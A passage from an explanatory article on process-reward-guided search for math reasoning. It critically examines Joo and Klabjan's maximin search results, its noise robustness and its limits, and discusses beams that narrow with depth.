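Joo and Klabjan report average relative improvements of 17% to 35%, but the figures in the table give averages of only about 3% to 28%. The average absolute gain is 2.1 percentage points. The AIME sets dominate the relative figures because their starting accuracies are low. Each set has 30 problems, which the team ran three times, so the near-doubling from 8.9% to 16.7% amounts to seven more correct answers out of 90. In the paper's text, Phi's accuracy on AIME 2024 at N = 64 rises from 6.7% to 13.3%, which doesn't match the table.

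The results on GSM8K and MATH500 are better evidence. Maximin search scored an average of 1.9 points higher than beam search there and 1.6 higher than best-of-N, and it matched or beat best-of-N in all 16 comparisons. That consistency matters more than the headline result, because step-guided search has often failed to beat best-of-N. The selection step added about 0.3% to the running time.

In the noise test described earlier, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% and 16.9% of its accuracy at the two highest noise levels, while maximin search lost only 1.4% and 5.4%. The test used only 100 problems, so the difference in losses is about eight problems at each level. The paper gives two noise-free accuracies for ordinary beam search, 76% and 71%, and the reported losses match the 71% figure.

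The noise in this test was independent across prefixes, while the penalty is meant for errors that similar prefixes share. The robustness may come from how the method sets $B$, which grows with the variation in step scores within each chain. Added noise increases that variation and so raises $B$, which makes the search rely less on the scores and more on variety. Strong drift would also increase the variation, and so raise $B$, even if the scorer's ranking were sound.

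Maximin search has no effect when the search keeps a single prefix, because the penalty is then $B$ for every candidate. It therefore can't help a greedy search or the choice of the final answer, and the winning score stays as inflated as before. It also doesn't change the scorer's bias, so a threshold on the scores would work no better.

### Beams that narrow with depth

A search can also keep more prefixes where the scorer is least reliable. PRM-BAS, a 2025 method for problems with images, starts with a wide beam and narrows it as the chains grow. Joo and Klabjan's bound shows why this could work if noise shrinks with depth. In the earlier example, widening the beam from one prefix to two lowered the bound from 17% to 7%. If the noise later halves, the bound for a beam of one is about 3.5%, so adding a second prefix helps much less than it did at the start.

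Narrowing the beam doesn't help if the scorer's early errors are systematic, since a wide beam can fill up with prefixes that share the same flaw. Narrowing can also make scores fall, because selection inflation is smaller when there are fewer candidates. With the figures used earlier, going from 16 candidates to four would lower the winning score from 0.78 to 0.70 with no change in the reasoning.
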